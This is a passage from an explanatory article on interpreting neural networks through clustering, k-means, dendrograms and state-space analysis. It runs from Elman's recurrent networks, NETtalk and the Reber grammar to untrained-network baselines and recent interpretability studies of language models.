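# Analysing trained neural networks with clusters, vectors and dynamical systems

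## Activation vectors, state spaces and analysis after training

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. A training procedure adjusts those strengths, called weights, until the network performs some task, such as turning spelling into sound or predicting the next word of a sentence. The trained weights determine the network's output for any input, but training does not show how the network produces that output. Researchers therefore record the activity inside the network while it works and analyse the recordings. They may group the internal states, look for directions along which the states differ, or follow the states through time to see where they settle. Most of these techniques entered the field in the 1980s and 1990s through connectionism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's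 *Connectionism* defines as an approach to the study of human cognition that uses such networks as its mathematical models. Researchers now apply versions of them to large language models.

### Units, weights and activation vectors

Each unit has an activation, a number computed from the activations of the units that feed it. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) defines the influence of one unit on another as the sender's activation times the weight of the connection. An active unit therefore raises its neighbour's activation through a positive weight and lowers it through a negative one. Input units take their values from outside the network, output units give the result, and the hidden units between them are usually arranged in layers.

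A network with two input units and one hidden layer of two units, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Unit A receives the first input with a weight of 2 and the second with a weight of −1. Unit B receives them with weights of 1 and 4, and adds a constant of −2, its bias. Each hidden unit passes its sum, z, through the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum at A is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives an activation of 0.73. The sum at B is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, which gives 0.95. The list (0.73, 0.95) is the layer's activation vector for that input.

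| Input | Sum at A | Sum at B | Activation vector (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | (0.50, 0.12) |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | (0.88, 0.27) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | (0.27, 0.88) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | (0.73, 0.95) |

Each of these four vectors is a point on a plane, with A's activation along one axis and B's along the other. This plane is the layer's activation space, and each input has one point in it. A layer of 300 units has a space with 300 axes, which is impossible to draw, but distances and directions in it are calculated in the same way.

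In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria worked with a space of that size. The network learned to read English aloud from 2,998 one-syllable words. Its input was a sliding window of 13 letter positions, and its target output was the sound of the middle letter. Each letter, with its surroundings, makes one input, so the training words yield 12,744 points in the hidden layer's activation space. The output weights divide that space into regions, and points in different regions activate the output units for different speech sounds. Bullinaria describes learning as choosing the regions and mapping each letter, in its context, to the right one, both at once.

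### Why the weights are hard to read

A network's weights determine everything it does, but they are hard to interpret directly, partly because there can be so many. The small network above has four weights into its hidden layer, while Bullinaria's has 338 input units and 300 hidden units, which makes 101,400 weights between those two layers alone. The effect of a single weight also depends on the other inputs. In the small network, the weight of −1 from the second input lowers A's activation by 0.23 when the first input is off, but by only 0.15 when it is on, because the function that turns sums into activations flattens out towards its ends.

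The larger obstacle is that trained networks spread information over their units. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, contrasted localist and distributed representations. In a localist network, the designer assigns each unit one concept, such as "subject of the sentence", so anyone can tell the network's state from which units are active. But the designer must know beforehand which concepts the task requires and how many units to set aside for them. In a distributed representation, no unit is assigned a concept. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, gives the usual definition, in which each representation consists of the activation levels of all the units in a layer.

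The same units and weights then serve for many different inputs at once. Philosophers call this superposed storage, and Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, counts it among the standard features of such networks. It makes individual units poor evidence of how a network works. Bullinaria gave the reading network about ten times as many hidden units as the task needed, so that losing any one of them would hardly matter. An analyst would learn correspondingly little from inspecting each unit on its own.

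Elman disagreed with the tendency to conclude that "distributed" simply means "unanalyzable". Whole activation vectors can be related in orderly ways even when single units can't be interpreted. The psychologist Christopher Green (1994) gives the example of a network for letter shapes, in which the pattern for "E" is closer to the pattern for "F" than to the pattern for "C", because "E" and "F" share more strokes. Researchers use cluster analysis and related methods to find such relations.

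### Networks with a memory

The networks described so far treat each input in isolation. Language arrives one word at a time, and what a word does in a sentence depends on the words before it. The simple recurrent network, which Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, developed from an earlier design by Michael Jordan, handles this with one addition. Beside the input units sits a set of context units, one for each hidden unit. After every step the network copies each hidden activation into its context unit, through a connection whose weight stays at 1.0. At the next step the hidden units receive the new input and the context units together. In symbols,

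h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b),

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) the hidden activation vector, W and U the two sets of trainable weights, b the biases, and f the function that turns sums into activations. At the very first step there is nothing to copy, and Elman set the context units to 0.5.

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Representational Trajectories in Connectionist Learning*, compares the arrangement to a short-term memory, since the network receives its second input along with the state that the first one produced. Elman demonstrated this memory with artificial syllables. He strung the consonants b, d and g together at random, then replaced each b with "ba", each d with "dii" and each g with "guuu". He trained a network with 20 hidden units to predict the next letter. After a g, the network receives u three times, and it should predict another u after the first two and a consonant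 after the third. After 200 passes through the training sequence, Elman tested the network on a new one. It could not predict which consonant would come, because the order was random, but it did predict when a consonant was due. Since the input was the same for each u, the hidden activations must have differed from one u to the next.

For a recurrent network, the usual name for activation space is state space, and the path that the network's state takes through it over time is a trajectory. During "uuu" the trajectory passes through different points although the input stands still. With other weights, or a longer wait, a trajectory under constant input may come to rest at a fixed point, a state that the update rule maps to itself. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski wanted to model information processing in general as "the trajectory of a complex non-linear dynamical system", in a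 passage that Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, quotes with approval. (The "representational trajectory" of Clark's other title is something else, namely the course of a network's learning.)

### Learning fixes the function and leaves the method open

Training compares a network's outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Smolensky points out that training sets no target values for the hidden units, so the network can use any method that yields the right outputs.

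Elman's smallest experiment shows that a network's performance may not reveal its method. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Elman built a stream of 3,000 bits in which two random bits always preceded their exclusive-or, and trained a network with two hidden units to predict the next bit. Only every third bit was predictable, and after 600 passes the network's average error dropped at those bits. Its individual outputs showed that it applied the exclusive-or rule at every step rather than only at the predictable bits, and it predicted the random bits correctly only by chance. One hidden unit had become highly active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated, although the training did not specify these roles and the error curve did not reveal them. Networks that receive both bits at once arrive at a different solution.

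An analyst cannot determine what a network has learned from its architecture and training data alone. Clark recounts how Elman first failed to teach a recurrent network a small artificial grammar with relative clauses. The network did not generalise to new sentences. In such a case, principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which activation vectors vary most, can show that the internal states do not encode features like singular and plural. Elman then presented the simplest sentences first and mixed in harder ones over five stages. With the same architecture and the same kinds of sentences, the network learned the grammar.

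Clark concluded from this that connectionism changes the order of explanation in cognitive science. Classical cognitive science begins with what linguists call a competence theory. According to Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, such a theory describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem, specifying more than the function to be computed but less than a particular algorithm. Researchers then look for mechanisms that could carry out the solution. In Green's account of Clark's book *Associative Engines* (1993), connectionists reverse the procedure. They start with only the surface phenomena, assume no principles behind them, and train a network to reproduce them. They look for principles that describe what the network does only after training, using cluster analysis and principal components analysis. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark accordingly treats internal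 representations as something cognitive science must explain, whereas the older approach took them as its foundation.

Green objects that only a partisan would assume from the outset that the bottom level of the mind is a connectionist network. This is a fair complaint against a theory of human thought, but it does not apply to the more modest project of explaining the network itself, where the bottom level is a network by construction. Clark's own reservation matters more for that project. According to Green, Clark warns in the book against mistaking the statistical analyses for the real explanation, because they leave out important facts about how the system changes over time.

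*The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) raised a different doubt. Clark had called a fully interpreted cluster analysis "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory", thinking of results such as Elman's word-prediction network, whose hidden states formed groups for nouns and verbs. But Steven Finch and Nick Chater had obtained very similar groups without a network, by counting which words occur near which others in a large collection of online discussions. Thornton inferred that the clusters mainly reflect the training text. That inference is somewhat too strong, because a network that has absorbed the statistics of its text does contain them, and Finch and Chater themselves concluded that Elman's type of network was sampling these statistics successfully. Still, we cannot tell from a cluster diagram alone what the network contributes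 and what was already in its data.

### Three questions about internal structure

Connectionists often expressed their findings as claims about what a network "represents". Stich complains that Clark never defines the word, and asks when in training an activation vector begins to represent a pattern and whether it can do so by degrees. Much of the evidence can be assessed without answering these questions, by checking whether the activations contain a given structure, whether training put it there, and whether the network uses it.

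The answers can differ even in the two-unit network above. Suppose its hidden weights keep their random initial values and an experimenter trains only an output unit to detect whether the first input is on. Training gives the output unit a weight of 4 from A, a weight of 0 from B and a bias of −2.5. The output is then 0.74 for (1, 0) and 0.60 for (1, 1), against 0.38 for (0, 0) and 0.19 for (0, 1), so a threshold of one half classifies all four inputs correctly.

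A plot of the four activation vectors shows two clear groups that are unrelated to the task. They divide the inputs by the value of the *second* input, so (0, 0) lies near (1, 0), and (0, 1) lies near (1, 1). Points within a group are less than 0.5 apart, while points in different groups are about 0.7 apart or more. Training did not produce this structure, because the hidden weights never changed. Clark may be right that random weights represent nothing, but they still pass differences between inputs on to the hidden layer. A careful analyst therefore repeats the analysis on an untrained control, the same network with random weights. The network does not use the grouping either. The groups differ mostly in B's activation, and replacing that activation with any other number leaves the output unchanged.

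Bullinaria used discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups of points, to study how the reading network distinguished the long "i" of "pint" from the short "i" of "hit". With 160 points in the 300-dimensional space, the separation was perfect. It was also perfect when Bullinaria assigned the points to the two groups at random, because with more dimensions than points, some direction will separate almost any grouping. With all 511 examples from the training words, the share of the variation that lay between the groups was 0.98 for the true labels and 0.61 for random ones, so the distinction was real. Yet the direction misclassified new words that the network pronounced correctly, so the network was evidently distinguishing the two sounds in some other way. Bullinaria similarly notes that an analyst may group activation vectors by distance, but the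 network never computes those distances, and its output depends only on how its output weights combine the activations.

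## How cluster analysis groups a network's activations

Cluster analysis sorts activation vectors into groups whose members lie close together. It uses only the distances between the vectors, not information about the inputs that produced them. Connectionists mostly used hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of groups within groups. Researchers who study language models also use k-means, which requires the analyst to choose the number of groups beforehand.

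### Building a dendrogram

Suppose a network with two hidden units produces the vectors (0.9, 0.1) for "cat", (0.8, 0.2) for "dog", (0.2, 0.9) for "eat" and (0.1, 0.7) for "see". After recording them, the analyst chooses a distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. To calculate it, one squares the difference on each hidden unit, adds the squares and takes the square root. "Cat" and "dog" differ by 0.1 on both units, so their distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. Four words make six pairs:

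| | dog | eat | see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| **dog** | | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| **eat** | | | 0.22 |

The algorithm joins the closest pair, "cat" and "dog", and from then on treats them as one item. It now has to measure how far this pair lies from each of the other words, and the rule for doing so is the linkage. Average linkage takes the mean of all distances between the members of one group and the members of the other. The pair is therefore (1.06 + 0.92)/2 = 0.99 from "eat" and (1.00 + 0.86)/2 = 0.93 from "see". "Eat" and "see" are only 0.22 apart, so they join next. That leaves two groups, and the mean of the four distances between them is 0.96. The algorithm joins them at that distance and stops. The dendrogram records the three joins (the drawing is not to scale):

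```
cat ──┐
      ├───────────────────────┐
dog ──┘ 0.14                  │
                              ├── 0.96
eat ───┐                      │
       ├──────────────────────┘
see ───┘ 0.22
```

The distance between two words in a dendrogram is the height at which their branches first meet, so words on neighbouring lines can be far apart. "Dog" and "eat" are neighbours here, but their branches meet only at 0.96, and swapping "cat" and "dog" would separate them on the page without changing the tree. To get separate groups, the analyst cuts the tree at some height. A cut at 0.5 gives two groups, while a cut at 0.2 gives three, because "eat" and "see" join above that height.

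Other linkages measure the gap between groups differently. Single linkage uses the two closest members, which would put the last join at 0.86. Complete linkage uses the two farthest, which would put it at 1.06. Both give the same tree for these four words, but they often give different trees for larger sets of vectors. Single linkage tends to produce chains, in which each vector is close to the next but the ends are far apart. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring language models' internals, avoids chains by using Ward linkage. At each step, Ward linkage makes the join that adds least to the spread within groups.

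Cluster analysis can also use distances other than Euclidean distance. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses average linkage to cluster interventions, which are deliberate changes inside a network, on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Its distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index, which is the number of members two sets share divided by the number of distinct members in the two sets combined. This distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no members in common. The analysis leaves some concepts outside every cluster.

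### Choosing the number of groups first

In k-means, k is the number of groups. The algorithm starts with k points as centres and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

With k set to 2 and the first centres placed on "cat" and "dog", the words "eat" and "see" are initially grouped with "dog", the nearer centre. The centre of that group then moves to (0.37, 0.60), the mean of its three members. "Dog" is now closer to the centre on "cat", so it switches groups. This gives the same two pairs as the tree, and no word moves again.

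K-means outputs only a list of groups, which doesn't show that "cat" and "dog" are closer to each other than "eat" and "see" are. The groups can also depend on where the centres start. If k is 3 and the centres start on "cat", "eat" and "see", then "cat" and "dog" end up together. If they start on "cat", "dog" and "eat", then "cat" and "dog" stay in separate groups, even though they are the closest pair. Analysts usually run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the least spread.

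The value of k also determines how fine the groups are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies k-means to the output weights of OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with one vector of output weights for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. At k = 10, one cluster contains stems such as "correl" and "estim". At k = 1,000, one contains economic terms, and at k = 5,000, one contains words related to bees, including "Honey". Most of the clusters make sense as groups of related words, but we can't conclude from them that the model has 10 categories, or 5,000.

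K-means has the practical advantage of comparing each vector with only k centres, whereas ordinary hierarchical clustering starts by computing the distance between every pair of vectors. Elman recorded roughly 27,000 vectors from the word-prediction network, which would require more than 370 million distances. The early studies reduced this number by averaging vectors before clustering them.

### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

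According to *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994), the idea of applying hierarchical clustering to hidden units came from Stephen Hanson. He suggested it to Sejnowski and Rosenberg, whose paper *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) described NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Like Bullinaria's network, NETtalk received text through a sliding window. Its window covered seven letters, and the network had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stood for features of speech sounds, such as voicing and vowel height, and the other five for stress and syllable boundaries.

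Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that had learned to pronounce the 1,000 most common English words with 95% of the sounds correct. On average, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given letter. One unit responded only to vowels, but most responded to several regularities, so examining units one at a time revealed little. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the correspondences between letters and sounds, such as "c" pronounced as "k". The training words contained 79 of these. For each correspondence, they averaged each hidden unit's activation, producing 79 vectors of 80 numbers, and they clustered these vectors by Euclidean distance with complete linkage.

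The tree separated the vowels completely from the consonants. Below that division, vowels grouped mainly by letter, while consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and they could not match individual units across networks by function. Yet the three trees showed the same hierarchies, apart from some details. This was probably the study's most important result, because it meant that a description in terms of clusters could hold for more than one set of weights.

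The experimenters had in effect built the division between vowels and consonants into the target outputs, which makes it less surprising. Vowels were marked for stress, while other letters had arrows pointing towards the stressed syllable, and the units for vowel height were of little use for consonants. Hidden vectors that must produce such different outputs tend to lie apart, and all three networks had the same targets, so each would tend to show the division. The lower branches are more informative, because nobody had specified that vowels and consonants should be grouped on different principles.

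### Nouns and verbs from word order

Elman applied the method to a simple recurrent network with 150 hidden units, trained to predict each next word in a sequence. A computer program wrote 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 words. It used 13 classes of nouns and verbs, such as human nouns, breakable objects and verbs of perception, and 15 templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food. The network received only the words, with no category labels in its inputs or targets. Each word had its own input unit, so the input for "woman" was no closer to the input for "man" than to the input for "smash". The sentences followed one another without a break, and the network went through them six times.

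The network could not predict the next word exactly, because many different words could follow any given beginning. Elman therefore compared its outputs with how often each possible next word followed in the training text. He calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when their proportions are identical. The mean cosine was 0.916, so the network had learned the probabilities quite well.

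Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through the network once more and recorded the hidden vector at every word. He averaged the vectors for each distinct word, which gave 29 averages. The cluster tree of these averages had two main branches, one for nouns and one for verbs. The verbs divided according to whether they needed a direct object, could take one or never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included separate groups for breakable things and food.

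These groups can arise from prediction alone. If two words tend to precede the same words, accurate prediction requires similar outputs after both, which similar hidden vectors can easily produce. Elman explains the group of words for large animals, which included "dragon", by the verbs that followed them, such as "chase", "break" and "smash".

Averaging can create such groups by itself, so Elman also clustered all the individual vectors. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch. Within the branch for "boy", most occurrences at the start of a sentence lay together, as did most of those at the end. The branch for "girl" was arranged in the same way.

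Elman also tested the trained network on an invented word, "zog". He gave it an input pattern that the network had never received and put it in place of "man" in 10,000 new sentences, which the network processed once with its weights frozen. In the new tree, "zog" occupied the position that "man" had held. Elman had left two input units unused during training, and training cannot adjust the weights from a unit that is always off. The position of "zog" must therefore have come almost entirely from the context units, which carried the effects of the preceding words. An averaged vector may thus reflect a word's usual surroundings as much as the word itself. Elman compares the result to a language learner guessing the meaning of a new word from where it occurs.

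### The nodes of the Reber grammar

With English-like sentences it is debatable which categories a network ought to have. An artificial grammar removes that doubt, because the experimenter knows exactly which distinctions the task requires. The best-known example is the Reber grammar. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks and the Reber Grammar in PyTorch* (2023), the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced it in the 1960s to study how people learn regularities that they cannot explain. It consists of six nodes with lettered arrows between them:

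| Node | Possible letters and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to node 1, P to node 2 |
| 1 | S back to node 1, X to node 3 |
| 2 | T back to node 2, V to node 4 |
| 3 | X to node 2, S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3, V to node 5 |
| 5 | the string ends |

To generate a string, one starts at node 0, picks one of the two arrows at random, writes down its letter and moves to the next node. TXS and PTVV are grammatical, for example. Each letter appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone doesn't determine which letters can come next. After TX the next letter must be X or S, but after TXX it must be T or V. A network that predicts correctly must therefore keep track of the node.

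Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained a simple recurrent network with only three hidden units on 60,000 strings from this grammar. In testing, they counted a letter as predicted if its output unit exceeded 0.3, and they rejected a string at the first letter the network had not predicted. The network accepted all of the 20,000 grammatical strings it was given. Out of 130,000 random strings, it accepted the 260 that were grammatical and rejected the rest.

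They then recorded the hidden vector after each letter in a small set of strings and clustered the vectors by Euclidean distance. The clusters matched the nodes, with all the vectors from a given node grouped together whichever letter had just arrived. This explains the network's success, because the context units supply information about the current node, and the hidden units combine it with the next letter to produce a vector for the next node. The network therefore behaved much like a finite-state machine, an idealised device that moves between a fixed set of separate states. Other researchers went on to extract such machines from clusters.

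Within each cluster, however, the vectors formed subgroups according to the path that had led to the node. At node 5, for example, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups, although all of them were complete. A finite-state machine for this grammar would be in the same state after each. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proposed the name "graded state machine" for networks whose states vary in this way.

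The match between clusters and nodes depended on the small number of hidden units. A network with 15 hidden units also learned the grammar, and needed fewer strings to do so, but only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 each had several, divided according to the arrow the network had followed to reach the node. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, conclude that clusters correspond to nodes only when there are very few hidden units. An analyst who saw only the larger network's tree might not recognise the grammar in it, even though the network followed the grammar perfectly.

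Having few hidden units also had a disadvantage. The letters X and S can follow both node 1 and node 3, and some networks with three hidden units developed almost identical vectors for these nodes. As a result, these networks could not tell the first X in a string from the second.

The researchers also followed the clusters through training in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, using a simpler grammar that produced 12 strings. The vectors already clustered by letter before training, and training rearranged the clusters to suit the network's predictions. After 100 passes, vectors for letters that could precede the same letters had moved together, but the network still responded almost identically to the first S in the grammar and to the second, which ends the string. By 700 passes, the vectors for the second S had separated from those for the first and grouped with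 those for the V that also ends a string.

### From distances to labels

A dendrogram shows that, under the chosen distance and linkage, the vectors in one branch lie closer to one another than to those in another branch. It doesn't show which differences are important to the network. In a further experiment, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on strings of at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, both P and V are possible, and the network's output for P was 0.54. After TSSSXXV, only V is possible, because a P would make the string too long, and the output for P was 0.02. Both strings lead to the same node, and their activations differ only slightly, because of the extra S several steps earlier. In a dendrogram, differences like these appear as low subdivisions, which an analyst might well dismiss as noise.

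The labels on the branches come from the analyst. Elman acknowledges this about the word tree, writing that "the content of the categories is not known to the network". If Elman had given all 29 words nonsense names like "zog", the network would have received the same input patterns and produced the same tree. A reader could then have described one branch as the words that usually come first in a sentence, but would have had no reason to call any of them animate. The label "animate" relies on English speakers' knowledge of cats and rocks, which was not part of the network's training.

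Automated methods also depend on external labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) compares several clustering algorithms in a test with 10,000 prompts in 20 languages. The algorithms worked on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as combinations of a few features out of many. Because the algorithms number their clusters arbitrarily, the test matched each cluster to the closest language before scoring the result.

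Labels for clusters are more convincing when someone else has drawn up the categories beforehand. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychological studies of the 1970s. For each of more than 40 language models, they ran k-means on the items' vectors, with k equal to the number of human categories. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 for the best hidden layer, so the clusters reflected much of the human grouping but far from all of it.

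Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that derive word vectors from which words occur near each other, scored about as well as the language models. This resembles Finch and Chater's result with word counts. Shani and colleagues also compared the vectors with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, for example. For most models, the correlation between the ratings and the vectors was below 0.2. So a cluster may have the right members to be labelled "birds" and still lack the internal structure of the human concept.

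Researchers still routinely use clustering on the largest models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity and used hierarchical clustering to place similar ones next to each other in a chart. They also ran k-means with k = 10, which put joy and excitement in one group, sadness and grief in another, and anger and hostility in a third.

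Claude named the ten groups, presumably by reading the lists of words, as a human analyst would have done. These names are still interpretations, even though they come from the network under study. Sofroniew and colleagues did not consider the groups surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, might produce similar ones from the same stories or even from the emotion words alone. They treated the clusters as a sanity check on the vectors and relied on interventions for evidence that the vectors affect the model's behaviour.

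## When clusters mislead: untrained networks, averages and arbitrary distances

Clusters in a trained network are evidence of learning only if they were absent before training. Kolen looked for them in an untrained network with two hidden units, whose weights were drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kolen ran every string of up to eight letters from the Reber grammar through the network and recorded the hidden vectors. The vectors for each node of the grammar formed tight clumps, much as they do in trained networks. Kolen concluded that this clustering, the most cited "discovery" of recurrent network training, did not depend on training.

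### How random weights sort strings by node

Kolen's explanation begins with what a single input does to the whole state space. Suppose the state is a point (x, y) in the unit square and there are three possible inputs. Input 1 moves the state to (0.5x, 0.5y + 0.5), input 2 moves it to (0.5x, 0.5y), and input 3 moves it to (0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y). Each input halves distances, so it squeezes the square into one of its quarters: the upper left for input 1, the lower left for input 2 and the lower right for input 3. The quarter that contains the state therefore shows which input came last.

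The position within that quarter shows the input before the latest one. After input 3 and then input 1, the state is (0.25x + 0.25, 0.25y + 0.5), which lies in the lower right part of the upper left quarter wherever the state began. Each earlier input narrows the region further, so states lie closer together the more of their latest inputs they share.

A simple recurrent network with random weights behaves in much the same way. If the same letter follows two different states, it adds the same amount to each unit's total input in both cases, so only the recurrent weights and the function 1/(1 + e^−z) can change the distance between the states. The slope of that function is never more than 1/4, so the distance shrinks unless the recurrent weights stretch it at least fourfold. With two units and Kolen's distribution, fewer than 1 in 300 random draws of the weights can stretch it that much. Mathematicians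 call a map that shrinks all distances like this a contraction.

Contraction alone would group strings by their recent letters. These groups match the nodes because, in the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine the node. For example, a string that ends in S has reached node 1 if the letter before was T or S, and node 5 if it was X or P. The last two letters also determine the node for strings with other endings, if the marker that opens each string counts as a letter. A network that only retains a trace of its last two inputs will therefore have a separate region for each pair of letters, and each region will belong to one node.

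This result is weaker than that of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, whose trained network with three hidden units had a single cluster for each node. In a random network, the vectors for node 1 lie in at least two places, because the latest letter is T in some strings and S in others. Kolen's clusters look more like those of the trained network with 15 hidden units, which also split several of the nodes. Training had probably contributed something even there, because node 5 had a single cluster although both S and V lead to it. Grouping by the latest letter would have split that cluster in two.

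Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989) examined an untrained network before Kolen did. In *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, they clustered its hidden vectors and found, within the group for each letter, subgroups that reflected the letters before it. They attributed these subgroups to the recurrent connections rather than to learning. The distances were small because the initial weights were small, and the whole tree was only about 0.6 high. The clustering program scaled each tree separately, so a reader who ignored the scale could have mistaken these slight differences for large ones.

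### The untrained network as a baseline

The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater called this early structure, which comes from the way the network is built, the architectural bias of recurrent networks. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková argued in reply to Kolen that clusters can be useful without being learned. In many sequences, the last few symbols are a good guide to the next one. A Markov model predicts the next symbol from these alone, by counting how often each symbol follows each recent context. If an untrained network groups its states by recent symbols, its clusters can serve as the contexts of such a model.

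Their proof uses the contraction described above. In a network with N hidden units whose activations lie between 0 and 1, no two states are more than √N apart. If every input multiplies the distance between states by at most C, where C is less than 1, then two histories that end in the same n symbols lead to states at most Cⁿ√N apart. With 16 units and C = 0.5, ten shared symbols bring any two states to within 0.004 of each other, whatever came earlier.

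To measure how much these clusters could predict, Tiňo and colleagues discarded the network's output layer. They ran the training sequence through the network, grouped the hidden vectors with k-means and counted which symbols followed the vectors in each cluster. For a new sequence, they found the cluster nearest to the current hidden vector and predicted the next symbol from its counts. K-means places more centres where there are more vectors, so it distinguishes longer histories in the crowded regions. This resembles a Markov model with variable memory, which uses a longer history only for some contexts.

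They tried the method on two sequences of four symbols, using networks with 16 hidden units and averaging over ten runs. The first sequence recorded whether the activity of a chaotic laser was rising or falling, and by how much. The second consisted of strings such as 1243 and 1133, in which the second half mirrors the first, with 3 standing for 1 and 4 for 2. The score was the average of −log₄ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. Perfect prediction scores 0, and treating all four symbols as equally likely scores 1.

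| Predictor | Laser | Mirrored strings |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Outputs of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser sequence, clusters from the untrained network did nearly as well as the fully trained network. Anyone who had clustered only the trained network might have attributed this performance entirely to training. The mirrored strings are harder to predict with a short memory, because symbols in the second half depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. Since parts of the strings are random, the best possible score was about 0.48. Training took the network from 0.68 to 0.52, about four fifths of the way to that limit, and its clusters improved too. Because the untrained control gave different results on the two tasks, it needs to be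 run each time.

Some designs deliberately use the structure of untrained networks. In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén discuss echo state machines, in which the recurrent weights keep their initial values and training adjusts only the output layer. Kolen had suspected that ordinary training often works similarly, by adjusting the output weights to label clusters the network already has.

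Language models also need to be compared with untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then used standard automatic methods to generate explanations of the features and score them. In many settings, the random models' scores were similar to those of the trained models. High scores therefore don't show that the features are part of anything the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with randomised models and measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature that responds to one particular word is much easier for a model to produce than one that responds to an idea.

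### Word classes from averaging alone

Elman built his tree of nouns and verbs from averaged vectors, and averaging can produce word classes even in a network that has learned nothing. Tony Plate pointed this out to Elman, who reported it in a footnote. Suppose one hidden unit, because of its random weights, responds only to the previous word. Its activation is 0.2 after "boy", 0.8 after "girl", 0.3 after "eat" and 0.9 after "see". If the verbs "chase" and "like" each follow "boy" and "girl" equally often, the unit's average for both verbs is 0.5. If the nouns "cat" and "dog" each follow "eat" and "see" equally often, its average for both nouns is 0.6. A tree built from these averages separates the verbs from the nouns. The division comes from the text, in which words of the same class have the same neighbours.

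The single occurrences show no such division. "Chase" after "boy" (0.2) is closer to "cat" after "eat" (0.3) than to "chase" after "girl" (0.8). Elman therefore also clustered the individual vectors, and the resulting tree still had branches for single words and separated nouns from verbs.

That rules out Plate's artefact, but the division into nouns and verbs is better evidence of learning than the grouping of each word's occurrences. Untrained networks already group their states by the current symbol, so the occurrences of each word might well have shared a branch from the start. The division into nouns and verbs is less likely to appear without training, because random weights from a word's input unit move the state in a direction unrelated to the word's class.

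A comparison by Čerňanský, Makula and Beňušková (2007) of Elman's type of network before and after training on sentences with recursive structure supports this reading. Before training, the clusters corresponded to contexts of individual words. Training rearranged them by word category and grammatical subcategory. The network still predicted from its recent inputs, as a Markov model does, but it now treated those inputs as nouns or verbs rather than as particular words. The finding held for sentences with about as much nesting as people can handle.

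### Neighbours with different outputs

Even clusters produced by training may not match the distinctions the network uses. Bullinaria's reading network pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, including the irregular ones. Bullinaria first averaged its hidden vectors for each of the 65 main pairings of a letter with a sound, much as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done for NETtalk. Clustering these averages gave a tree that looked sensible, with vowels, consonants and silent letters in separate groups. There were a few oddities, such as the "k" sound of the letter "k", which fell among the silent letters.

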